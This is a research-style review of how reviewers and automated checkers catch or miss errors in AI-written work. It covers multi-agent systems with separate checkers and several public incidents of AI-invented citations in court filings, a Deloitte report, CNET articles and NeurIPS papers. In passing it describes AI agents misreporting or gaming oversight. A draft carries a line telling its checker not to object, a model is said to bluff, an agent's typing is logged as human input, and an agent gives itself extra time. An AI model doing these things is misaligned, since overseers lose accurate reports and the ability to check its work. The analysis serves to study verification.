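Among pull requests written by AI agents, Chowdhury and colleagues found that developers merged 45.2% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. This gap doesn't show that AI review makes a merge less likely, because people may not review changes they don't want. The researchers point to vague, low-value comments as a cause, but they analysed comments only on the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that developers had closed without merging. The 127 that developers merged may have had comments just as poor.

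Vendors report more favorable results. Chowdhury and colleagues quote a 2025 report by Qodo, which sells an AI reviewer. In that report, 81% of the developers using such tools saw better quality, and 80% of pull requests drew no human comments once AI review was on. The second figure could mean that the AI had dealt with everything, or that people had stopped reading.

People appear to be reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on those with no trace of AI, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the decline. Reviewers may be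 overloaded, or an AI reviewer may already have made the comments they would have written.

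## Case reports of AI authors with separate checkers and error ledgers

Revert rates and comment counts rarely show what happened to a particular error. A few smaller projects have published enough of their records for outsiders to follow individual errors from the draft to the check, and sometimes past it. The people who built these systems also wrote the reports, and most of the reports had no comparison group, so the cases are better evidence of how checks work and fail than of how much they help.

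### One checker with the sources and one without

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system that writes short documents from material a user supplies. One agent, the Composer, writes a draft. A second, the Corroborator, compares every claim with the sources and labels the draft "substantiated" or "fabricated". If the draft passes, a third agent, the Critic, scores it from 0 to 100 without seeing the sources. A draft that scores below the threshold, typically 85, goes back to the Composer with comments. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models.

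The software doesn't give the Critic the function that lists the source documents, so it can't look at them whatever its instructions say. Waites reasons that a reader who knows the evidence will overlook gaps in the argument. With the retailer's report, the Corroborator could check the 28% against the complaint logs, while the Critic might notice that the report never defines "summer".

In early 2026 the system took on 474 tasks and completed 327. The Corroborator judged 733 drafts and labeled 381 of them (52%) fabricated. One unsupported claim was enough for that label. The 52% is also a share of drafts, not of finished documents. If every task took one rejected draft and one accepted draft, the rate would be 50% even though every task ended with an acceptable document.

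The nearly even split shows that the Corroborator neither approved nor rejected everything, which Waites takes as a sign that it was exercising real judgement, but tossing a coin would also give an even split. Nobody independently compared a sample of drafts with the sources, which would have been necessary to find out whether the verdicts were right.

The Critic's scores rose by an average of 24.9 points from first draft to last in the 98 tasks that Waites analysed. Part of that rise may come from the stopping rule, which ends a task once a draft reaches the threshold. Under that rule, the last score would usually be higher than the first even if the scores only fluctuated at random.

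The Corroborator's individual objections are more convincing than these averages. When the system tried to document its own memory, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row. One draft claimed "comprehensive provenance tracking", but nothing in the sources described links between the stored documents. Another claimed that agents routinely searched earlier work by its metadata, and the Corroborator replied that they had no tool to do this. A third presented something that had happened once, at a user's request, as normal behaviour. A reader without the sources would probably have accepted all three claims.

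The drafts passed after the documentation was improved, with no change to the software. Waites says the rejections were right even where a feature existed, because the sources didn't describe it. The Corroborator therefore tests whether the sources support a claim, not whether it is true. If the retailer's old summary were among the sources, the outdated 28% figure could pass.

Waites also used the paper, which the system wrote under his direction, to overrule the checker. An appendix states that the human author vouches for certain technical details and that "the Corroborator need not object to these factual claims". Such an instruction may be reasonable when a person takes responsibility for the details. But an AI author could write the same sentence, so a checker should not take instructions from the draft it is checking.

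### The task that ended in a refusal

In another task, the user asked for a summary of a literature review, including its main themes and conceptual frameworks. The only source was a raw transcript of a partly failed search, and its titles, authors and snippets were not enough to write the summary honestly.

| Draft | What the Composer wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes and frameworks | "Fabricated" |
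| 2 | An admission that the source did not fit the task, and a request for clarification | "Fabricated" |
| 3 | A plain list of the papers | Substantiated, but the Critic gave it 28 |
| 4 | A refusal to invent themes, with four alternatives | 85 |
| 5 | A fuller refusal, with advice on preventing such tasks | 92 |

Waites argues that the structure made honesty the best strategy, and that nobody had instructed the agents to refuse. But the Composer's instructions forbade fabrication, and all the agents shared a prompt telling them to admit uncertainty. They could also read theory about how organisations should handle impossible tasks, because they were drafting a paper on that subject. Waites mentions an earlier task that had the same outcome without the theory, but no experiment separates the effect of the structure from that of the instructions.

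The second draft also casts doubt on the 52%. According to Waites, it included an admission of the problem and a request for help, yet the Corroborator flagged it as fabricated. That looks like a false alarm, and nobody knows how many of the other 380 verdicts were also false alarms.

### Five agents and a proof checker

In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes directing five Claude agents over five weeks in July and August as they proved theorems in number theory, wrote a compiler and designed a small chip. One agent coordinated the work, and the others handled mathematics, the compiler, the chip and evidence. Whenever an agent added a result to the shared record, a second agent from the same model family had to verify it in a separate session.

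The final check on proofs was Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Hickey read none of the proofs. He reports that no incorrect proof reached the record, as expected, since Lean accepts only valid ones. The proofs are therefore trustworthy, but this result doesn't show how often the agents got them wrong at first.

A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement if the agent mistranslates the question. Suppose the retailer wants a proof that complaints did not rise between spring and summer, and an agent writes this in Lean as "spring minus summer is at least zero", with both counts as natural numbers. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 360 − 500 is 0. The statement is therefore true of any two counts, and Lean will accept a proof of it even if complaints rose from 360 to 500.

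Hickey's main protection against this is a "certificate", which restates the result in simpler terms. Lean checks that the original statement implies the restatement, so the certificate can be weaker than what the agents proved but not stronger. A person then reads the certificate and decides whether it matches what they wanted. In the retailer's case, a good certificate might show that the result holds for any two numbers, but the reader would still have to notice that this makes it useless.

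The agents also had to write down requirements before starting work, and those proving a statement were not allowed to weaken it to make the proof easier. These rules leave less room for mistakes, but Lean can't check whether the written requirement matches what the person intended.

Lean's guarantee also covered only part of the project. In the first chip design that Hickey submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store the chip's state, came from designs checked in Lean. The other 614 came from hardware code that agents had written directly. Other tools checked that later versions of the design matched that code, which is weaker than proving that the code meets the specification.

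### What Hickey's ledger contains

The project's error ledger has 255 numbered entries, or about 18 a day from 7 to 20 July. The numbering runs to 256 because the agents skipped 79. The errors caught include measurements presented as more general than they were, outdated citations, effects attributed to the wrong mechanism, and mathematical statements whose types changed their meaning, as in the subtraction example.

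Some catches came from Lean and others from agents checking each other's work. Hickey doesn't say how many came from each, and classified only the first 78 entries by type. The ledger total therefore doesn't show how much the second agent added.

The total also omits errors caught after 20 July, when the agents stopped numbering the catches they recorded. Work continued until 11 August, so a chart of the numbered entries would wrongly suggest that errors stopped abruptly.

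Hickey describes several mistakes that lasted for a while:

- The agents believed they had been the first to formalise certain results. On the final morning, a search found public predecessors for two of them, one under a different name.
- The project circulated a figure for the cost of verification internally, then withdrew it the same day when a second run changed it by a factor of 52.
- Hickey's working time in the last 4.86 days first came out at 44 hours 25 minutes. Some of that was an agent typing into other agents' terminals, which the logs had recorded as human input. The corrected figure is 37 hours 21 minutes.

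Hickey had a reason to prefer the shorter working time, because it supports his argument that one person can direct a large project. He excluded input only where the sending agent's own log proved that the agent had typed it, except for four minutes of uncertain authorship, which he excluded but reported separately. This is a good use of a second record, and it also shows that a log can record a message accurately but list the wrong author.

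### A ledger of permitted claims

Software can't check most research papers the way it checks a proof, but it can recompute their numbers. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes ScientistCrew, a system that uses 30 specialist agents to turn a folder of finished results into a paper. Before any text is written, one agent compiles a claims ledger, which lists every claim the paper may make, with its evidence, scope and strength. This ledger limits what authors may write, unlike an error ledger.

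Programs recompute the numbers from the raw results and check that quotations appear in the cited abstracts. Separate AI auditors judge whether each citation supports its sentence and whether each claim stays within the evidence. When a check fails, the agent that made the error must fix it before the next stage begins.

In five real runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised eight false alarms. The largest group of errors concerned layout, such as a caption that mentioned bold entries when the table had none. Other errors mattered more, such as a figure whose axis started at 50, which exaggerated a drop.

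Nguyen and Bagci then planted eleven defects in one finished paper. They changed five citations to refer to the wrong paper and reworded six claims to go beyond the evidence. The auditors flagged all eleven defects in each of three attempts. They raised two false alarms on the untouched claims and none on the untouched citations.

Finding all eleven defects is a good result, but the test was small. An auditor with a true recall of 76% would find eleven out of eleven about one time in 20. The three attempts used the same defects, so they add little evidence about other defects. At least one defect was also easy to spot, because the edited sentence contradicted itself by saying that two changes were significant and that both intervals included zero.

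A manual audit found less favorable results. Two people checked two papers by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent. Two of the single agent's papers covered the same tasks as ScientistCrew's.

| Errors found on the two shared tasks | ScientistCrew | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 0 of 260 checked | 1 of 299 checked |
| Overstated claims | 3 of 86 checked | 2 of 64 checked |
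| Faulty citations or references | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

ScientistCrew used about 90 times as many output tokens and made the same number of errors. Two papers per system are far too few to show that the systems are equally accurate. ScientistCrew also makes each number traceable, which the error count doesn't measure. But anyone paying for the extra checks to get a more accurate paper would want better evidence that they work.

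One of the overstated claims got past the auditor partly because of the claims ledger. A paper said that wrong labels reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor matched the sentence to a ledger entry about logistic regression and accepted it. The same auditor flagged the sentence when it reviewed the paper without the ledger.

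Nguyen and Bagci responded by listing what the study had not tested. Across all five papers, the new auditor caught four of the five overstated sentences, up from three, and flagged 21 of 173 acceptable sentences, down from 24. They wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences the people had marked, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

### A reviewer that reran the research

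In each of five runs reported in Fujimura (2026), *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an agent using GPT-6.1 Sol chose a research question, studied it with public data and wrote a paper, without research advice from people. A reviewer running Claude Opus 5.5 then reran the whole analysis from the stored records, checked that the plans came before the results, and compared the claims with the evidence.

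The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five first drafts but still made 40 findings, and the main ones were about interpretation. One abstract opened with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results. Another paper took its ground truth from a database and then checked it against labels from the same database.

The only critical finding concerned a study of whether satellite data help to identify wetlands with similar flooding patterns. In a control test the agent had planned, shuffled satellite data changed the results as much as the real data did. The agent had also written a rule in advance for qualifying its conclusion, but the abstract presented the real data's effect without the qualification. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established".

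The numbers were right, so rerunning them would not have exposed this fault. The reviewer also needed the plan and the control results. This supports keeping work records, although Fujimura did not test the same reviewer without them.

The reviewer reran the author's code, so a mistake in that code would have produced the same wrong answer. The author also accepted all 40 findings, 29 fully and 11 in part. The findings may all have been sound, but an author that rejects none offers little protection against a reviewer's false alarms.

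The reviewer did not see the final versions either. Nobody reran the analyses after the revisions or checked whether they had introduced new errors. Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, later read the finished papers without the code or data. Their average ratings for correctness were 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5, respectively, but Muse Wonder recommended rejection in two of its ten reviews.

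The work records also had errors. In three runs, the research agent responded a second time to an old message telling it to resume work, and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds. Fujimura therefore took all timings from a separate management agent's records.

### An AI verifier and the Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows most clearly what can get past an AI checker, because human experts graded the answers that the checker had approved. In the study, an AI agent called Aletheia attempted 700 problems that were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a public website.

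Aletheia has three parts, all using a Gemini model. A generator proposes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves an answer or the attempts run out. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often recognised flaws it had missed earlier when it was given an answer without the reasoning behind it. The paper suggests that long reasoning may misleadingly support a wrong answer, which is close to Song's explanation for why a fresh session should help. It also suggests that training may encourage models to bluff.

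The verifier approved answers to 212 of the 700 problems. Experts reached these verdicts on 200 of them:

| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The experts rejected more than two thirds of the approved answers as wrong, and another quarter as beside the point. But the filter still saved them work, since they had 212 answers to read instead of as many as 700. The experts graded only the answers the verifier had approved, so the results don't show how many good answers the verifier rejected.

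Aletheia did much better on easier problems. It answered 29 of 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 96% on those 29. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. These tests used a different version of the agent, but even an unchanged verifier can be expected to do worse on harder problems.

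A checker's approval is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the author is usually wrong. Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 answers are correct, it approves 450 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, so 82% of the approved answers are correct. If only 5% are correct, it approves 45 correct answers and 190 wrong ones, and the share falls to 19%.

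### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

The 50 answers in the middle row of the table are real examples of the fault that Lean can't catch. Problem 75 shows how hard that fault can be to notice. The problem asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists, and Aletheia correctly answered the question as worded on the website. The site had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts later pointed out that Erdős had left out a condition on the size of the graph. A verifier comparing the answer with the problem as written would have had no reason to object.

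Another internal model solved a stronger version of the problem using essentially the same argument as a 1982 paper, without citing it. The researchers went through the logs but had difficulty telling whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it from its training data. A log of one session can't show everything the model learned beforehand.

Fewer of the 13 successes also looked new as people searched the literature. By February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted eight as solutions that already existed and five as apparently new. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, revised in March, they counted only four as new. They excluded problem 397, which turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) still reported four in November. The experts had judged the mathematics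 correctly in these cases, but checking whether a result is new requires a separate search of the literature.

### Later results

In February 2026, two newer versions of Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Most of the experts accepted four of the first version's answers and five of the second's, a total of nine out of twelve.

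The headline result was six out of six because each problem had at least one accepted answer. But the researchers had to choose the better answer, and they admit using their own expertise to do so. A user with only one version would have received one or two unacceptable answers without knowing which.

One of these had passed an extra round of review. The reviewing model had judged the proof fixable and revised it, but experts found that the final version still relied on a rule that doesn't hold without further assumptions. On another problem, five experts accepted the second version's proof and two did not. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether the proof was detailed enough, so expert grading depends partly on each grader's standards.

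More recent work increasingly uses Lean for the final check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's August results on ten open problems all came with Lean proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also requires a Lean proof or disproof for each of 68 Erdős problems that were still open that month. GPT-6 Astra, since succeeded by a newer model, solved two of them (3%). A Lean check would have blocked flawed proofs like the 137 that got past Aletheia's verifier, but it would not, by itself, have blocked the 50 correct answers to the wrong questions.

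### Which check catches which fault

The cases have different tasks and models, so their error rates can't be ranked. The kinds of fault are easier to compare.

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults that did or could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, in Hickey's project | Invalid proofs | Valid proofs of the wrong statement |
| Programs in ScientistCrew | Wrong numbers, invented references | Claims wider than the study |
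| AI checker with sources, in Waites's system | Unsupported claims | Errors in the sources |
| AI reviewer that reruns a study, in Fujimura's runs | Omitted results, misleading abstracts | Errors in the author's code |
| AI verifier, in the Erdős study | Some flawed proofs | Flawed proofs, misread questions |
| Human experts, in the Erdős study | Flawed proofs, misread questions | Earlier solutions in the literature |

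The first two checks, Lean and recomputing every number, are very reliable because they compare the work with something exact. They don't test whether the author asked the right question or described the answer fairly. AI reviewers and people had to look for those faults, and sometimes caught them. A team that adds either check should therefore expect the remaining errors to be mostly about meaning, and should focus its reading on those.

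### What an error ledger can measure

Hickey's 255 catches sound like evidence of good checking. They could equally be evidence of poor drafting, because the number of catches depends on both:

catches = errors made × recall

The ledger's 255 catches don't show how many errors got through. If the checks had caught 85% of the agents' errors, 45 out of 300 would have got through. If they had caught 10%, 2,295 out of 2,550 would have. The same problem applies to ScientistCrew's 85 catches and to Waites's 381 rejected drafts, which may also include false alarms.

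Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Suppose authors make 200 errors a month and reviewers catch half. If the authors improve and make only 100, catches and misses both fall from 100 to 50. If the reviewers instead get careless and catch only a quarter of the 200, catches also fall to 50, but misses rise to 150. A manager who sees only the ledger can't tell whether the authors improved or the reviewers got careless.

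Rewarding a high count would make matters worse, because people can inflate it by creating errors for the checks to catch, as Zhou and Yu (2026) warn in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*. They built a research system that logs every refusal by its automatic checks, and before the main study they wrote down what each of their 21 measures could not show. They also hold that a value is not evidence that a check is effective if the check itself forces that value. By that rule, the zero invalid proofs in Hickey's record describe only what the record contains, not how well the agents work.

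Planting known errors gives an estimate of how many errors a check misses, as does carefully auditing a random sample of finished work. Zhou and Yu's claim that the misses of their own checks are unmeasurable is therefore too pessimistic in general. ScientistCrew's hand audit found three errors in two papers that had passed every check, which is better evidence of the quality of the finished work than the 85 errors the checks caught.

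Capture-recapture would be another option, but an ordinary ledger rarely shows which errors two reviewers both found. When Lean rejects a proof, the author repairs it before the second agent sees it, so nobody learns whether the second agent would have found the same fault. A team could find out by occasionally sending the same uncorrected draft to both reviewers.

Ledgers are still useful for learning which errors recur, even when the total number of errors is unknown. Hickey says each of his project's working rules came from a practical failure. Nguyen and Bagci turned ScientistCrew's eight false alarms into tests, so that a later change to the software can't bring the same faults back unnoticed.

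An entry is more useful if it names the earlier checks that missed the error. For the retailer's stale 28%, the entry could record that the same-session review had passed the report and that the fresh-session review had caught the contradiction. After 50 such entries, the retailer could count how many errors the second review caught that the first had missed. The count would show whether the second review was worth doing, though it wouldn't include errors that both reviews missed.

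## Errors that were released despite review

When mistakes reach a court, a client or a reader, the people responsible sometimes have to explain in writing what went wrong. Their letters and sworn statements show how work passed from author to reviewer under real deadlines, which experiments rarely show.

### Invented cases that passed between two law firms

In April 2025, two law firms represented Jackie Lacey in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. The court had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to settle a dispute over which documents State Farm had to hand over. He asked both sides for a brief. Lacey's ten-page brief had 27 legal citations. About nine were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The federal court's file, C.D. Cal. (2025), contains Wilner's order and sworn statements from three of the lawyers.

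The errors came from an outline that a partner at the first firm, Ellis George, wrote while he was busy preparing for a trial. He researched it with two legal AI tools and Google's Gemini, then emailed it to the second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning that he had used AI. An associate there used the outline to draft the brief.

| Lawyer | Part in the brief | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Wrote the outline, approved the draft, and took charge of filing | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
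| K&L Gates associate | Wrote the draft and checked the cases he had found himself | Someone had already checked the cases in the outline |
| K&L Gates partner | Gave high-level comments on the draft | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

Wilner found the first errors because the brief's argument interested him and he looked up the cases. One decision did not contain the long quotation attributed to it, and he could not find another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, at all. He asked the lawyers about both at around 4 pm on the day they filed. Two hours later they sent a new version that replaced those two passages, and said the references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. The lawyers found these, and disclosed the use of AI, only after Wilner ordered a check of every citation.

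The K&L Gates partner later wrote that he had been confident the problem went no further than the citations Wilner had questioned. It would have been better to treat the citations Wilner looked up as a sample, because two failures in any small sample are a good reason to check the rest. Wilner did not record how many he looked up, but if he found two bad citations out of six, the same rate across the brief would give about nine, which is what the full check found.

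Wilner struck the brief, denied Lacey's lawyers the documents they wanted and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his fees for the matter and $5,000 went towards the insurer's legal costs. He did not penalise any individual lawyer. He wrote that he had almost included the false material in a judicial order.

K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without specific training, and none of those working on the brief had used one. But the policy did not cover AI-generated text that another firm sent by email.

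The lawyers' later checks weren't independent either. All three submitted nearly identical lists of errors, and the Ellis George partner wrote that he had compared his findings with his colleagues'. Two of the statements also use almost the same words to make the same mistake, calling the case Wilner had asked about "Boone" instead of "Booth".

### A firm with a written checking policy

A firm can also file false citations even when its policy requires lawyers to check them. On 9 April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI "hallucinations". Before using generative AI, the firm's lawyers must complete two training modules, which include the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Its office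 manual also requires them to check every citation an AI program produces. The firm wrote that its lawyers had not followed these rules, and that its general review of citations had also missed the errors.

The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. According to Legal Cheek, it told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

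Sullivan & Cromwell corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion. Some corrections remove or replace whole quotations, but many only change a page number or a date. The firm didn't separate the AI's errors from its lawyers', though it wrote that some appeared to be manual. It also reread its other filings in the case and found errors in five of them that it did not attribute to AI. The citation review had therefore also missed human mistakes, which a rule to check only AI-written passages would not have caught.

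It is hard to learn more from this case about why the review failed. The firm did not name the AI program (Insurance Journal, 2026), nor did it say who wrote the motion, who reviewed the citations or whether the reviewer opened any of the cases. The letter is consistent with either a careless review or one that consisted only of a signature.

Sometimes the reviewer has no time to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

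### More than 2,000 court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 116 cases when Willison (2025) wrote about it in late May 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026).

Some of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking filings more closely. The database also tracks decisions, so it can miss a false citation that a lawyer withdraws before a judge rules on it (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

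We can learn little about review from most of the cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, who usually have no colleague to check their work. Stanford CIS also analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. The two cases above are unusual because they involved large firms, where several people could have caught the errors.

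### False references in a government report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to carry out an independent check of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000.

Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, reported that the published version contained three nonexistent academic references and a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) explained that the false references came from a formatting step at the end of the project. Staff gave AI tools a complete list of sources and the draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations according to a style guide, but some came back wrong. Staff also used AI to shorten a summary of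 a Federal Court case.

A formatting step seems unlikely to change the substance of a report, so a reviewer may not think to repeat the checks afterwards. In this case, staff had the list of sources they had given the AI, and a short program could have flagged every citation in the output that was not on it.

Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In a September letter, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output as its policies required and had corrected some errors but not all. In an October letter, its chief executive apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The accounts could both be true if somebody looked over the citations but skipped a required step. However, the first suggests that the firm needs a better check, and the second that it needs to enforce the one it has. Neither letter identifies the reviewer or describes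 what they compared.

An academic who studied welfare noticed the errors and contacted a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, according to emails that DEWR later released. On 22 August the journalist asked about four sources. Another of the emails, sent five days later, contained questions about court cases. Deloitte then reviewed the whole report and found further errors.

Tadros and Karp found that the corrected report deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and had a rewritten reference list. *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR's web page for the report, described the changes only as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". DEWR replaced that version with another corrected one in February 2026. Deloitte refunded part of its fee, which Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, puts at A$98,000,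 or about 22% of the price.

### Articles that editors had approved

An early case from publishing shows that naming a reviewer isn't enough to keep errors out. Starting in November 2022, the technology site CNET published 77 personal finance articles produced with an in-house AI system. The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click on it to learn that AI was involved, Fortune (2023) reports. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that a human editor had reviewed, fact-checked and edited every article, according to Windows Central's *CNET proves the point*.

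CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* recounts that in January 2023 the news site Futurism revealed CNET's use of AI to write articles, then found errors in one of them. CNET audited the rest and corrected 41 of the 77 AI-written articles (53%), according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

That figure overstates how serious the errors were. Guglielmo said only a small number needed substantial correction, and the minor problems included incomplete company names and vague language. There is no comparable figure for articles by CNET's human writers, which might also have needed many small corrections.

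The audit is more damaging to the original review. MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* describes it as the work of CNET's own team, so people at CNET could find faults that its editors had approved. The auditors may have had more time, or may have read more carefully because they now expected errors. A record of what the editors had checked the first time might have settled the question, but CNET published none.

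### Invented references in accepted papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, assigns three to five expert reviewers to each paper. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them, or about 1%. Ansari sorted the references by what was wrong with them. In 66, every detail was made up. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with the wrong title, and four gave a working link to a different paper. Two were unfinished templates, and one gave a plausible title for a paper that did not exist.

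Ansari argues that the references got past reviewers because each combined several kinds of misleading detail. This is plausible for references with working links, since a reviewer who clicked would have seen a real paper. But one reference listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another began with "Firstname Lastname". The reviewers probably didn't read those. Ansari had no information about what the reviewers did, only the references and GPTZero's notes on them.

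Adding reviewers barely helps with a task that nobody has assigned to them. If each of four reviewers independently has a 2% chance of looking up a given reference, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%. Journal reviewers reading for substance found only about a third of planted errors, and reference lists probably get much less attention. A program could look up every reference in every paper.

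The 100 references also don't show what share of invented references reviewers miss, because GPTZero scanned only accepted papers. The count leaves out any that reviewers caught and authors removed, and any in rejected papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which reports roughly 300 papers with invented references at computational linguistics conferences, has the same limitation. It suggests that reviewers were short of time, but too few of the reviews are public to test this.

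One of the 100 false references may not have come straight from an AI model, because it had already appeared in an early version of another paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from there, but a person could also have copied it by hand.

### Testing the likely causes

Four explanations come up repeatedly in discussions of such failures. The documents support some of them much better than others.

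| Possible cause | Lacey | Sullivan & Cromwell | Deloitte | CNET | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person assumed that another had checked | Yes, in sworn statements | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely, as editors had the job | Unknown |
| Reviewers did not open the sources | Yes | Very likely for the invented case | Very likely for invented works | Unknown | Very likely for most |
| Reviewers did not know about the AI | Yes | Unknown | Apparently they knew | They knew, but readers often did not | Unknown |
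| No record of what had been verified | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The best-supported explanation is that the reviewers didn't open the sources. Anyone who had tried to read *Booth v. Allstate* would have found that the case doesn't exist, as Wilner did. The reviewers in Lacey's case read the brief for its argument, and because the false citations mostly supported sound legal points, they had no reason to be suspicious.

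Only Lacey's case clearly shows people taking less care because they expected someone else to check. It is unclear how common this is because the other organisations didn't publish individual accounts.

Disclosing the use of AI would probably have helped in Lacey's case. The associate trusted the outline because he trusted the partner who sent it, and he might have checked the citations if he had known where they came from. But CNET's editors approved articles they knew AI had produced, and Deloitte's letter implies that its reviewers also knew which material came from AI. The client, DEWR, may have known less. It had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code, but the letter mentions no such agreement for the citations.

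Missing records are the hardest cause to test, because the organisations may have kept records that they never published, and a record might not have prevented the errors. In Lacey's case, however, a record could have helped. The associate knew which citations he had checked. If he had sent the draft with a list that marked the others "not verified", Ellis George would have known which ones still needed checking before filing. At five minutes each, checking all 27 citations would have taken two and a quarter hours.

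People can fill in such a list without checking anything, just as nurses sometimes sign without checking when a rule requires two signatures. The list is harder to fake if each entry must quote the passage that supports the claim, because a program can then check that the passage is in the source.

Haste is a fifth possible cause. The Ellis George partner blamed the rush to meet a filing deadline, and the Delaware lawyer received his brief at the last minute. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency filing, although the firm did not use that as an excuse. A reviewer who gets the work an hour before it is due can't check much of it, whatever the policy requires.

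Automatic lookups would solve only part of the problem. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for comparing AI's legal work with real court records, but Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. A program that only checked whether each case exists would have caught two of the roughly nine bad citations in Lacey's brief. Most of the others named real cases but had the wrong quotation or page number, so a program or a person would also have had to compare those citations with the text of the decisions.

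Review can also fail when everyone does their job. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety research to describe how a plausible but wrong output can pass through review steps that each work as intended. This may have happened at NeurIPS, where reviewers could do everything the conference expected of them without looking up a reference. This explanation doesn't fit Lacey's case, in which the lawyers admitted that they should have checked.

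### Errors that never became public

Popchanovska and colleagues studied 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, all of them publicly reported. Like the cases above, such collections contain only failures that somebody discovered and made public:

public failures = errors made × share missed by review × share later exposed

Review that works very well and review that works badly can lead to the same number of public failures. For example, there would be 100 public failures if authors made 10,000 errors, review missed 2% of them, and outsiders exposed half of those it missed. There would also be 100 if authors made 1,000 errors, review missed 80% of them, and outsiders exposed one in eight of those it missed.

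Invented references are probably also overrepresented among public failures, because any outsider with a search engine can show that a book doesn't exist. Showing that a consultant drew the wrong conclusion from a real book takes expertise and usually leads to an argument. An outdated figure, such as the retailer's 28%, would be unlikely to make the news.

In every case above, someone outside the organisation exposed the problem: a special master, an opposing law firm, an academic, a news site or a detection company. These cases may overstate how well outsiders review compared with insiders, because errors that insiders catch before release do not become public cases. Sullivan & Cromwell gave no figure for the false citations its review had stopped in other filings, so it may have stopped hundreds or none.
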